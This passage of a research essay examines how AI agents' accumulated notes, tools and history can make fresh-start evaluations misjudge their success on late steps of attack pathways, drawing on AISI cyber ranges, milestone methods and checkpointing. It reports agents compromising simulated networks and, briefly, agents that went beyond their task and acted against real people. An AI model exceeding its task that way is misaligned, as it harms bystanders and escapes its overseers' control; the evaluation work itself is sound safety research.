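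This was one run per model, and Quantum Zeitgeist is a secondary source. Still, the difference is large, and the harness can't explain it if both models had the same one. The race doesn't show how much either model gained from experience during the game. A strong model may both play better and make better use of what it has learned. The Continual Harness results on Pokémon games suggest this, because a small Gemini model stalled early.

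Agents can also accumulate experience together. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those numbers alone don't show whether shared findings helped later agents. Testing this would require comparing them with agents that worked on the same problem without access to the exchange.

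### Does lasting learning need new weights?

Researchers disagree about how much an agent's state can replace further training. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, favor using state. They argue that an agent may learn something in one session that it needs in the next, but retraining a large model after every session would be far too expensive. Fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions also tends to erode a model's general abilities. Adding a note or a skill costs little and takes effect immediately. Guan and colleagues similarly object that training on one task after another typically makes a model forget earlier tasks.

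Other researchers emphasize the model itself. Shi and colleagues conclude from their 54 benchmarks that harness design "does not substitute for base-model capability". In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues recommend training models to use harnesses well, including acting on feedback, recovering from errors and deciding when to stop. Neither group claims that an agent must retrain itself while it works. But if a model needs training to use feedback well, then what an agent can learn without new weights depends on how its developer trained it.

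Cost does not always favor leaving the weights unchanged. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and Toolformer cost no more to run afterward, whereas notes take up context each time the model reads them. Fine-tuning is therefore better value for a lesson that an agent will use for years than for one that it needs this afternoon. The agent in *Prime Agent* keeps its lessons as state for now, and the records of its runs can also serve as training data for later models.

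Agents that rewrite their own prompts and files can forget, just as models can when their weights are updated. When Chen and colleagues tested such agents, later lessons overwrote earlier ones.

The main disagreement is over what an agent can put into words or code. Table names, passwords and working programs are easy to store, and a model can use them as soon as it reads them. Judgement is harder to write down. Even with its full history of 120 poker hands in its context, Sonnet came almost no closer to the simulated expert. This could mean that such judgement has to be trained into the weights, or only that current models are poor at drawing lessons of this kind from a long record. Newer models may do better without any change in method, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

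To separate these explanations, researchers could collect one record of experience, give it to one copy of a model as text, fine-tune a second copy on it, and test both on new problems of the same kind. If the second copy did much better, the record would have contained something the first couldn't extract by reading. The study by Chen and colleagues can't show which explanation is right, because they kept the weights frozen in every run. The answer makes little practical difference for most agents in the middle of a task, since they have no access to their own weights. It matters more for someone who runs an open-weight model and can use both methods.

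### Does a tool library only ratchet upward?

If state can accumulate without limit, an agent's abilities might only ever increase. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) claims that once a dangerous tool enters an agent's library and proves useful, it persists through all later versions of the agent, which creates "an irreversible capability ratchet".

This is true of storage in only some systems. The agents in ContinualSkillBench had no instructions for deleting skills, so their libraries tended to grow. But *Prime Agent* lets an agent delete a skill or return to an earlier version, and KTCE deletes tools that rarely succeed. A tool can also stay in a library without being useful, as GPT-4o's large but little-used collection of skills suggests.

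Chen and colleagues tested whether abilities last. They gave agents built on Gemini 3.6 Flash a series of tasks and changed the kind of task every 50 tasks without telling the agents. At each change, they froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the series. They compared ReasoningBank, which retrieves lessons from similar tasks, with two methods that edit the harness. GEPA rewrites a section of the prompt, and Meta-Harness can also change the memory, skills and control code.

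The table shows the agent's gains over the original harness on the first kind of task in three of the series. The gains are in percentage points, measured first just after the agent had practised that kind of task and then at the end of the series.

| First kind of task | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with missing details | 12.5 → 4.5 | 15.5 → 2.5 | 9.5 → 11.5 |
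| Questions about a motor-racing database | 1.5 → 0.0 | 7.5 → −2.0 | −4.5 → −3.5 |
| Simulated science experiments | 1.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 7.5 | 8.9 → 4.4 |

Five of the nine gains shrank or disappeared, so the process is not a ratchet. The first row shows how this happens. The agent learned to ask users for missing details, then moved on to requests that contained every detail, where needless questions counted against it. GEPA had only one set of instructions for both kinds of request, and by the end it had lost most of its first gain. The other four results improved, so later experience sometimes helps with earlier work, though changes of one or two points may be chance.

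The final gains, averaged over four series and all kinds of task, were 3.7 points for GEPA, 2.5 for ReasoningBank and 1.4 for Meta-Harness. Meta-Harness is the most relevant to the claim about tools because it can store skills and code. It accepted an edit only if the edit improved results on the current kind of task, but it still finished below the original harness on several kinds of task, so an edit that helps at first can do harm later.

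Changing the model can also cancel a gain. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a harness evolved with Claude Opus scored 68.41 when used with Gemini on office-style workspace tasks, while the original harness scored 73.89. The researchers got better results when they also carried over a record of the earlier improvements and let the search continue with Gemini. Other evolved harnesses, including those from the Darwin Gödel Machine and *AutoSaddler*, have transferred well.

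A weaker version of the ratchet claim survives these tests. An agent or its operator can save every version of the agent's state, and copying files costs almost nothing. If sₖ is the score of version k on some task, the best score available after n versions is

max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

and this can't fall as n grows, provided that the model and the task stay the same. GPT-5.5 got worse at the grid puzzles as it kept revising its memory, but anyone who had saved the best version could still load it. To benefit, the agent needs some way to tell which version suits the task in front of it. For a single tool, that can be as simple as running it. A script that worked once will work again for as long as its target doesn't change, even if the agent that wrote it has become worse at everything else.

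## Why can a test from a fresh start misjudge the later steps of a harm pathway?

A harm pathway is the series of steps an actor takes from a starting position to a harm. To steal data from a company, for instance, an attacker might have to get into the network, reach the machine that holds the data and copy the data out. An evaluator can test an AI agent on each step separately, with a fresh start each time. In a real attack, though, the agent would reach the last step with hours of history in its context and a folder of its own notes and scripts. Its chance of completing that step could be higher or lower than in the test.

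### How the steps multiply

An agent completes a pathway only if it completes every step, so the probabilities multiply:

P = p₁(s₁) × p₂(s₂) × … × pₙ(sₙ)

Here sₖ is the agent's state when it reaches step k, and pₖ(sₖ) is its chance of completing the step from that state. A fresh-start test measures every step with an empty agent state, although the evaluator still has to supply the access or files that earlier steps would have produced. Starting with an empty state hardly matters at step 1, because the agent has done nothing yet, but it can matter a lot at step 10.

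Suppose a pathway has three steps, and an agent tested from a fresh start on each one succeeds 80%, 50% and 10% of the time. An evaluator who multiplies these rates expects the agent to complete the pathway 4% of the time. If what the agent learns on the first two steps raises its chance on the last one to 40%, the true figure is 16%, four times the estimate. If a faulty memory lowers its chance on the last step to 5%, the true figure is 2%, half the estimate.

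This kind of error matters most at the weakest step. Adding 0.3 to a success rate of 0.1 quadruples the product of the steps' rates, while adding 0.3 to a rate of 0.5 raises it by only 60%. So a change in the agent's state could greatly increase its chance of completing a pathway that an evaluator had ruled out because the agent succeeded at the last step only 10% of the time.

Small differences in an agent's success rate per step also compound over many steps. In a pathway of 32 steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes 19% of its runs, while one that succeeds 98% of the time finishes 52%. That three-point difference would be hard to detect by testing each step separately.

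Accumulated state has both helped and hurt agents on ordinary tasks. In Continual Learning Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled its sales-forecasting score when it had its history, but it played worse poker with its own notes. A test from a fresh start could therefore underestimate or overestimate an agent's performance at later steps. These results don't show which error is more likely in an attack.

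### Running the whole pathway

The direct remedy is to let the agent start at the beginning of the pathway and continue as far as it can. It then reaches each step in the state its own work has produced, so testers don't have to guess what that state would be.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a context window holds, so the harness compacts the history during the run.

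Results on this range changed quickly in 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete runs, in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from May, including some for a later checkpoint (a version saved later in development) of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Complete runs | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
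| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

The number of complete runs doubled between the two checkpoints, and AISI concludes that an estimate of a model's abilities can change without a new model release. The doubling alone is weak evidence for this, because two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least three runs about a quarter of the time by chance. But the later checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. A single run matters a lot in samples this small. For GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives 2 complete runs out of 10, one fewer than AISI's later post.

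A whole run can reveal weaknesses that separate tests miss. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. On separate cyber tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as the older Opus 4.5. An assessment based only on the separate tasks would have overrated it, although AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

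Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often succeed at single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix errors they caused themselves. If so, single-task tests should overestimate risk, yet Irregular concludes that they underestimate it. They would do so only if an agent's earlier work made its later steps easier.

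### A harder range

By December 2026, leading models could attack a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this range, in which the agent had to gain administrative control of the research part of a fictional company's network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish. A technical fault cut one more GPT-6 Astra run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

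These runs also give evidence that agents build up state during an attack. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents "combined what they learned across systems and built or repaired their own tools". AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. So the mechanisms that help agents with databases and software also operate in at least one simulated attack. We don't know how much they contributed, because the reported results don't include a comparison with agents that attempted the late steps without this history.

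If an agent completes a whole pathway 60% of the time, it must complete each step at least 60% of the time when it gets there, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors. The evaluator can therefore conclude that the agent can do the last step without knowing whether its success is due to experience during the task or to the model's original ability. A failed run is much less informative, because it gives no evidence about the steps after the one where the agent stopped.

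The Zero Energy results don't quite cover the whole pathway, because a mistake in the network's configuration let the agents reach protected systems from the start and skip some of the work of getting in. The range also had automated protection but no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. Some of these conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be. But AISI thinks that a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the agents' results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

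### What a whole run costs

A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On Zero Energy, the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. By these medians, AISI's 23 successful runs cost roughly $6,700. A government institute can afford this, but the total rises quickly if the evaluator tests many models or repeats each run fifty times.

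Building the range can cost more than running the agents. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Once every new model solves a range, it no longer shows which model is more capable, so the builders have to build another.

Testing an agent over a whole run also carries risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

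Evaluators can build simulated networks, but they may have no safe way to let an agent carry out every step of a pathway that includes laboratory work or deceiving real people.

### Few runs reach the late steps

Even when an evaluator can afford whole runs, the late steps get the least testing. In the three-step example with fresh-start rates, only four in ten runs would reach the last step on average. To see 20 attempts at that step, the evaluator would need 50 runs, which at $85 each would cost $4,250 for one model.

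Ten runs would often be too few to distinguish the possibilities in the example. If the true chance of completing the pathway is 0.04, all ten runs will fail 66% of the time. If it is 0.16, all ten will fail 17% of the time. An evaluator who sees ten failures therefore can't rule out that experience has quadrupled the chance of success.

AISI's data thins out in the same way. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 steps over ten runs, three of which completed all 32. The other seven must have averaged about 18, so most of them probably stopped well before the end. AISI also gave some models fewer long runs than short ones. In the April results, the curves for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex are each based on 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that.

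The runs that reach the late steps are also unusual ones. Suppose that in half of an agent's runs, it happens to write good notes early on. With good notes, it completes step 2 with probability 0.8 and step 3 with probability 0.4. With poor notes, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Now take 100 runs that reach step 2:

| | Start step 2 | Complete step 2 | Complete step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good notes | 50 | 40 | 16 |
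| Poor notes | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| All runs | 100 | 50 | 17 |

Of the 50 runs that reach step 3, 17 (34%) complete it. If all 100 runs had reached step 3, 25% would have completed it, the average of 0.4 and 0.1. The difference comes from selection, since step 2 removed most of the runs with poor notes.

The right figure depends on the threat. For an agent that works through the pathway alone, 34% is correct, because the same selection would happen in a real attack. But if a human expert helped the agent whenever it got stuck on step 2, runs with poor notes would also reach step 3, and the success rate there would be closer to 25%. The pathway as a whole would still become more dangerous, because twice as many runs would reach the last step.

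Selection also makes it hard to tell whether experience helps. A high success rate on late steps could mean that the agent learned from the early ones, or only that its weaker runs never got that far. Selection can also distort comparisons between models. If a weak model reaches step 20 once in ten runs, its result there comes from its luckiest run, while a strong model's result includes mediocre runs too. Among the runs that reach step 20, the strong model could therefore have a lower success rate without being worse at that step.

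When GLM-5.2 stopped making progress after step 11, it may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have had the skill but lost track of its work during the long run. AISI notes that the record of progress alone isn't enough to tell which. A fresh start at step 12 could help settle this, because an agent that succeeds there evidently has the skill. In that case, the fresh-start result would be higher than the agent's success rate in its own run.

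### More tokens or more experience?

An agent that has used 80 million tokens has more experience than one that has used 8 million, but it has also had ten times as much computation. Either could explain why it gets further.

AI agents do better on cyber tasks when they have more computation. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until researchers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models benefited more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

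An agent's success rate could climb with its token budget whether or not it learns from its failures. Suppose an agent learns nothing between attempts, has a 10% chance of completing a step each time it tries, and uses 5 million tokens per attempt. With a budget of 5 million tokens, it succeeds 10% of the time. With 50 million, it can make ten attempts, and its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

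The token budget also limits late steps more than early ones. An agent that needs 90 million tokens to reach step 28 has only 10 million left for the remaining steps. If it runs out during step 28, it gets the same score as an agent that could never have done that step, even though it might have finished with more tokens. On a very long pathway, an agent could learn a lot and still do poorly on the late steps because it had too few tokens left to use what it had learned.

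In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of budgets more broadly by running six models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They also used AISI's earlier data from The Last Ones and from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

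The benefit of a larger token budget varied widely. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the success rate by 11.7 points on average. On the software problems in SWE-Bench Pro, going from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while the later Mythos checkpoint was already completing most of the steps.

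They also compared using a fixed token budget for one long run with splitting it equally across ten short runs, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. This comparison is relevant to learning because the long run can build on all its earlier work, while each short run starts from nothing. The last column divides the gain from splitting the budget by the long run's room for improvement.

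| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long run | Ten short runs | Share of room gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | 57% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | 32% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 9% |
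| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 7% |

On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the model has no tools and submits answers. On the other three benchmarks, it works in an environment that keeps its files and programs from one step to the next, and fresh starts helped least there. The newest models sometimes did worse with ten short runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse this way on FrontierMath, though that test had only 12 problems.

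One would expect this if accumulated work is valuable in environments that keep it. An attack on a network also takes place in such an environment, so the comparison suggests that restarting an agent at every step could remove useful work. However, McFadyen and colleagues did not include the two cyber benchmarks in this comparison, so applying it to attacks is an inference.

Another, simpler explanation is that some tasks take many tokens to finish. If repairing a program takes 4 million tokens, ten runs of 3 million will all fail, even if the agent would learn nothing useful in a longer run. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs overtook one long run only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, compared with about 23,000 on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that each run needs enough tokens to make progress before extra runs help.

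Restarting a software problem erases both what the agent has learned about the code (agent state) and the repairs it has already made (world state). An attacker's agent that restarted on a compromised network might lose its notes but keep its access. The benchmark comparison can't show how much losing only its notes would set that agent back, because every short run lost both kinds of state.

The two methods also did not always use the same amount of computation, because the researchers ended a run if the model kept submitting equivalent answers. When the model got no feedback on its answers, 66% of runs on TerminalBench and over 90% on each of the other benchmarks ended this way. A long run could therefore stop with most of its budget unused, while ten short runs would each have a chance to use part of it.

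Part of the gain from fresh starts on HealthBench may also come from grading errors. A language model graded the answers, and its scores were noisy, so counting the best of ten runs favours answers whose scores are too high by luck. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are as likely to be too low as too high, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten. The grading on Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable, so the large gain there is harder to dismiss.

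To measure how much of an agent's success on a late step comes from experience, an evaluator would have to give two copies of the agent the same access and the same number of tokens at that step, but give only one of them the record of the earlier work.

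## How can an assessment test an agent in the state it will have reached?

To compare two copies of an agent at a late step, an evaluator must be able to start a test there. In a staged start, the evaluator supplies what the earlier steps would have produced, such as a working login or a set of files, and the agent continues from that point. In the earlier three-step example, 50 whole runs gave only 20 attempts at the last step, while 20 staged starts would give the same number. The evaluator also has to choose the history, notes and tools the agent starts with, which is harder to get right.

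### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used staged starts in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method divides a task into parts that the agent must complete in a fixed order, tests each part from a prepared starting point, and multiplies the success rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the estimate as

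P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of completing the second milestone once the first is complete. The formula has no term for the agent's state. Two runs can pass the same milestone with very different notes, and the method treats them as equivalent.

Phuong and colleagues started the agent from a solution written by a person, while Højmark and colleagues drew the starting point at random from the records of runs that had passed the previous milestone. Random draws preserve the selection effect described earlier. In that example, 40 of the 50 runs that completed step 2 had good notes, so random draws would supply good notes 80% of the time and give the correct success rate of 34% at step 3. Twenty tests from a single saved run would give about 40% if that run had good notes and about 10% if it didn't. A human-written solution has the same problem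 because it's only one of the many states an agent could reach.

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic problems, mostly with GPT-4o. They did 100 whole runs of each task and 100 runs of each milestone. When they counted a whole run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the real success rate fell within the method's margin of error on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, the real rate fell outside the margin on seven, and the estimates were consistently too low. The method misses agents that reach the answer by a route the evaluator didn't plan for.

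The first result suggests that staged starts can reproduce whole runs if the agent keeps to the expected route. But agents probably had little time to accumulate notes or tools in these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about runs that last for days. An agent that writes its own tools also has more ways to leave the expected route, for example by writing a script that completes two milestones at once.

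### When the agent never passes a milestone

If the agent fails a milestone every time, the milestone method gives an estimate of zero, which is unlikely to be exactly right. Phuong and colleagues therefore had a fallback, called expert best-of-N. At every turn, the model proposes several possible actions, and the evaluator ranks them by how probable the model considered each one. A human expert then goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method counts this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Converted back into a probability of success without the expert, the estimate over k turns is

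P(task) ≈ ∏ⱼ 1 / (iⱼ(iⱼ + 1)), for j = 1 to k

If the expert picks the first action, then the third, then the second, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or 0.7%.

Even a perfect first suggestion halves the estimate at each turn, so an agent that needs no help on a ten-turn task gets an estimate of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were far too low on every task and had little relation to the real success rates.

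The method would do even worse with agents that learn. If an agent spends one turn writing a useful script, the method at least halves the agent's estimate for that turn, although the script may make every later turn more reliable. The expert's choices also become part of the agent's history, so by the tenth turn the agent is working from a record of nine good decisions that it might never have produced alone.

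### What a perfect record of failures can prove

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what failing every test at every milestone implies about an agent that can try many times in the real world. They apply their method to a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every milestone of a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in a single trial.

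Forty failures still leave room for some ability. An agent that succeeds 8.8% of the time at each milestone would fail all forty runs with probability 0.912⁴⁰, or 2.5%. How dangerous such an agent is depends on what it loses when it fails. Let p be its chance of passing a milestone, k the number of milestones, and B the number of attempts it gets, where each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to pass all the milestones in a row, and its chance of completing the task is roughly

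B × pᵏ

If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only k successes among its B attempts, and the chance is roughly

(Bp)ᵏ / k!

Both approximations hold only while the chance is small. For the forty failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the risk stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress. An intruder whom the defenders expel after every mistake is close to the first case, and one who keeps every account already gained is close to the second.

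It also takes far more tests to show that the risk is low if an agent keeps its progress after a failure. With four milestones, showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed tests if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

These calculations rest on an assumption about learning. For every history h that the agent might have when it attempts milestone i,

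P(next attempt succeeds | h) ≤ pᵢ

where pᵢ is its success rate in the test. The history includes its memory and the state of its harness, so the agent must never do better in the real world than it did from the prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the tests can't check this assumption, and that it can fail if the agent improves from one attempt to the next. If experience raised the agent's success rate at each milestone from 8.8% to 20%, its chance of completing the task within 185 attempts would go from 1% to about 21%, even if every failure still sent it back to the beginning.

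The assumption can also fail without any improvement between attempts, if one hidden factor affects the whole run. Suppose that in 10% of runs an agent finds information that lets it reach both milestones of a task, and that in the other 90% it reaches neither. In separate fresh tests, it would reach each milestone 10% of the time. Multiplying those rates gives an estimated 1% chance of completing the task, but the agent actually completes it 10% of the time.

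### A benchmark that can start in the middle

The 120 tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* have staged starts built in. More than 50 specialists wrote the tasks, each of which has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, a team makes chips based on an old version of an open-source processor design. At level 1, the agent lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. At level 2, it uses this list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings, and at level 3 it adapts the fixes to the old design. At level 5, it reruns its earlier tests on an even older version and writes a notice for customers.

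An evaluator can run any series of consecutive levels, which the benchmark calls a block. For a block that begins at level 4, the researchers load the files and earlier work products that the agent needs, but keep the assignment and marking criteria the same. This can separate the results of earlier work from the agent's memory of doing it.

The main experiments don't use this feature. Every run began at level 1 and went through all 120 tasks in a fixed order, and the agent kept its notes and skills throughout. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels when it could revise each failed submission once. The published pass rates imply these counts:

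| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The number of marking criteria rises with each level, but the share passed doesn't fall steadily. Opus may have learned something at the early levels that helped it later, or the tasks that reached level 4 may have been easier for it. Starting a fresh agent on those 47 tasks at level 4, with the same files, would help separate the two explanations.

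The benchmark has no fresh-start control, so none of its scores measures the gain from retained knowledge. The researchers say that measuring it would require a matched comparison in which the harness returns to its initial state before each task. They report that a second submission after feedback raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems, but that increase reflects both the feedback and the extra try.

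Grading errors could also affect a comparison at a single level. A submission must meet every one of about 27 criteria to pass a level, and the grading model agreed with human graders on 96.9% of criteria. If it wrongly rejected 3.1% of met criteria, independently of one another, a perfect submission would pass about 42% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in a few ambiguous criteria, so the true pass rate should be higher, but an evaluator would still want to check close failures by hand.

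### Five conditions at one late step

A fuller comparison would run the same model at the same step under five conditions. This design is a proposal that combines published methods, and the results below are invented. The staged start comes from Phuong and colleagues, the fresh-start control from Continual Learning Bench, the use of expert procedures from SkillsBench, and the control for extra computation from studies of token budgets.

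The environment has to be identical in every condition. The evaluator takes a run that has reached the step, saves the network or workspace as the agent left it, and makes five copies. The evaluator then removes the agent's own notes and scripts from every copy and adds back whatever each condition requires. These notes and scripts count as agent state, even if the agent stored them on a machine it had broken into. All other files, accounts and access stay the same. Every agent also gets the same short briefing on what it can access. Otherwise, a fresh agent might fail only because it didn't know it already had a login.

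Suppose an evaluator does this with 20 saved runs, so that each condition has 20 trials:

| Condition | What the agent has besides the briefing | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | Nothing | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Own state | The history, notes and tools from the run that produced this environment | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Another run's state | The history, notes and tools from a different run that reached the same step | 8 of 20 (40%) |
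| Expert state | Notes and tools that specialists made for this step | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Extra computation | Nothing, but a larger budget that includes the tokens the original run used on earlier steps | 7 of 20 (35%) |

With n runs per condition, a rough 95% margin of error for the difference between two success rates is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For own state and the fresh start, this is 1.96 × √(0.0124 + 0.0080), or 28 percentage points. The differences are:

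| Comparison | Difference (points) | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Own state − fresh start | 35 ± 28 | The gain from the agent's accumulated state |
| Extra computation − fresh start | 15 ± 27 | What more tokens achieve without experience |
| Own state − extra computation | 20 ± 30 | Whether experience is worth more than the computation it took to acquire |
| Another run's state − fresh start | 20 ± 28 | How much of the benefit carries over to a different run |
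| Own state − another run's state | 15 ± 31 | How much of the benefit depends on knowing this particular environment |
| Expert state − own state | 15 ± 30 | How far the agent's own notes and tools fall short of what people can supply |
| Expert state − fresh start | 50 ± 27 | What an attacker with expert help could add |

Only the first and last differences are clearly above zero. The evaluator could conclude that testing from a fresh start underestimates the agent at this step, but not that experience is better than extra computation. The evaluator would need about 95 runs of each of those two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points between them.

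Even so, the 20 runs would change the risk estimate. If the agent completes the first step 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time, its estimated chance of completing the whole pathway is 8% using the fresh-start result and 22% using the result with its own state. Uncertainty about the last step alone puts the 22% estimate in a range of roughly 14% to 30%.

The control for extra computation is needed because a larger token budget alone can raise a score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a larger budget can also change how fast the best models appear to improve. The evaluator also has to decide whether the fresh agent should use its larger budget on one long attempt or several short ones. The fairest control would try both and keep the better average.

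The comparison with another run's state is especially relevant when attackers repeat an attack. If state from one run helps in another, an attacker could build a library once and load it into many agents. But some notes will be wrong in the new environment, such as a note about a password that only the first run had reset, so an agent loaded with them could score lower than one that starts fresh.

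When the evaluator saves the state also matters, because the last version of an agent's memory is not always its best. An evaluator who saves the agent's notes and tools at several points in each run can test whether an earlier version works better at the late step.

### What a saved checkpoint leaves out

Copying an agent's state requires software that can save and restore a run. AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes how Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework, does this. By default, Inspect saves a run after every 500,000 tokens, at the end of the agent's current turn. It stores the agent's messages and any compacted history, the files in chosen folders, and a log of events. It deletes these records by default once an evaluation finishes successfully, so an evaluator must change that setting to use them later.

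AISI built the feature to resume runs that crash. Using it to start several runs from the same point would take extra work, because the documentation describes only how to continue a failed run. Some of the details that are harmless after a crash could distort a comparison:

- Inspect saves files but not running programs or open connections. An agent that had a live session on another machine would lose it, and so would do worse after the restart than it would have done in an unbroken run.
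- It doesn't save or undo effects outside the test environment, such as a message sent to an outside service.
- It saves only the folders that the evaluator has listed, or the home folder by default, and always leaves out cache folders. A tool stored elsewhere disappears.
- It restores the record of how many tokens the run has used. An agent restored after 80 million tokens of a 100-million budget would have 20 million left, while a fresh copy would have all 100 million, so the evaluator has to reset the budgets.

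For safety, Inspect won't restore a run if the saved folders contain certain kinds of file, such as a program with a setuid bit, which runs with its owner's privileges instead of the user's. Attackers sometimes create such programs to gain control of a machine, and an agent in a cyber test might do the same. If it did so inside a saved folder, the evaluator couldn't restore its run. The evaluator might therefore lose some of the most capable runs and underestimate the gain from accumulated state.

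The evaluator can measure the effect of restarting by letting some runs continue uninterrupted and comparing them with copies restored from the same point. If the restored copies do worse at the late step, the checkpoint is missing something important. Copying the whole virtual machine, including its memory, would preserve running programs, but it takes more storage and still can't restore a connection to an outside service.

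### What the comparison would cost

Suppose an agent uses 60 million tokens to reach the late step and gets 10 million to attempt it. AISI's runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85 per 100 million tokens. At that rate, the 100 trials would cost about $1,900. The condition with extra computation accounts for nearly two thirds of this, because each of its runs gets 70 million tokens.

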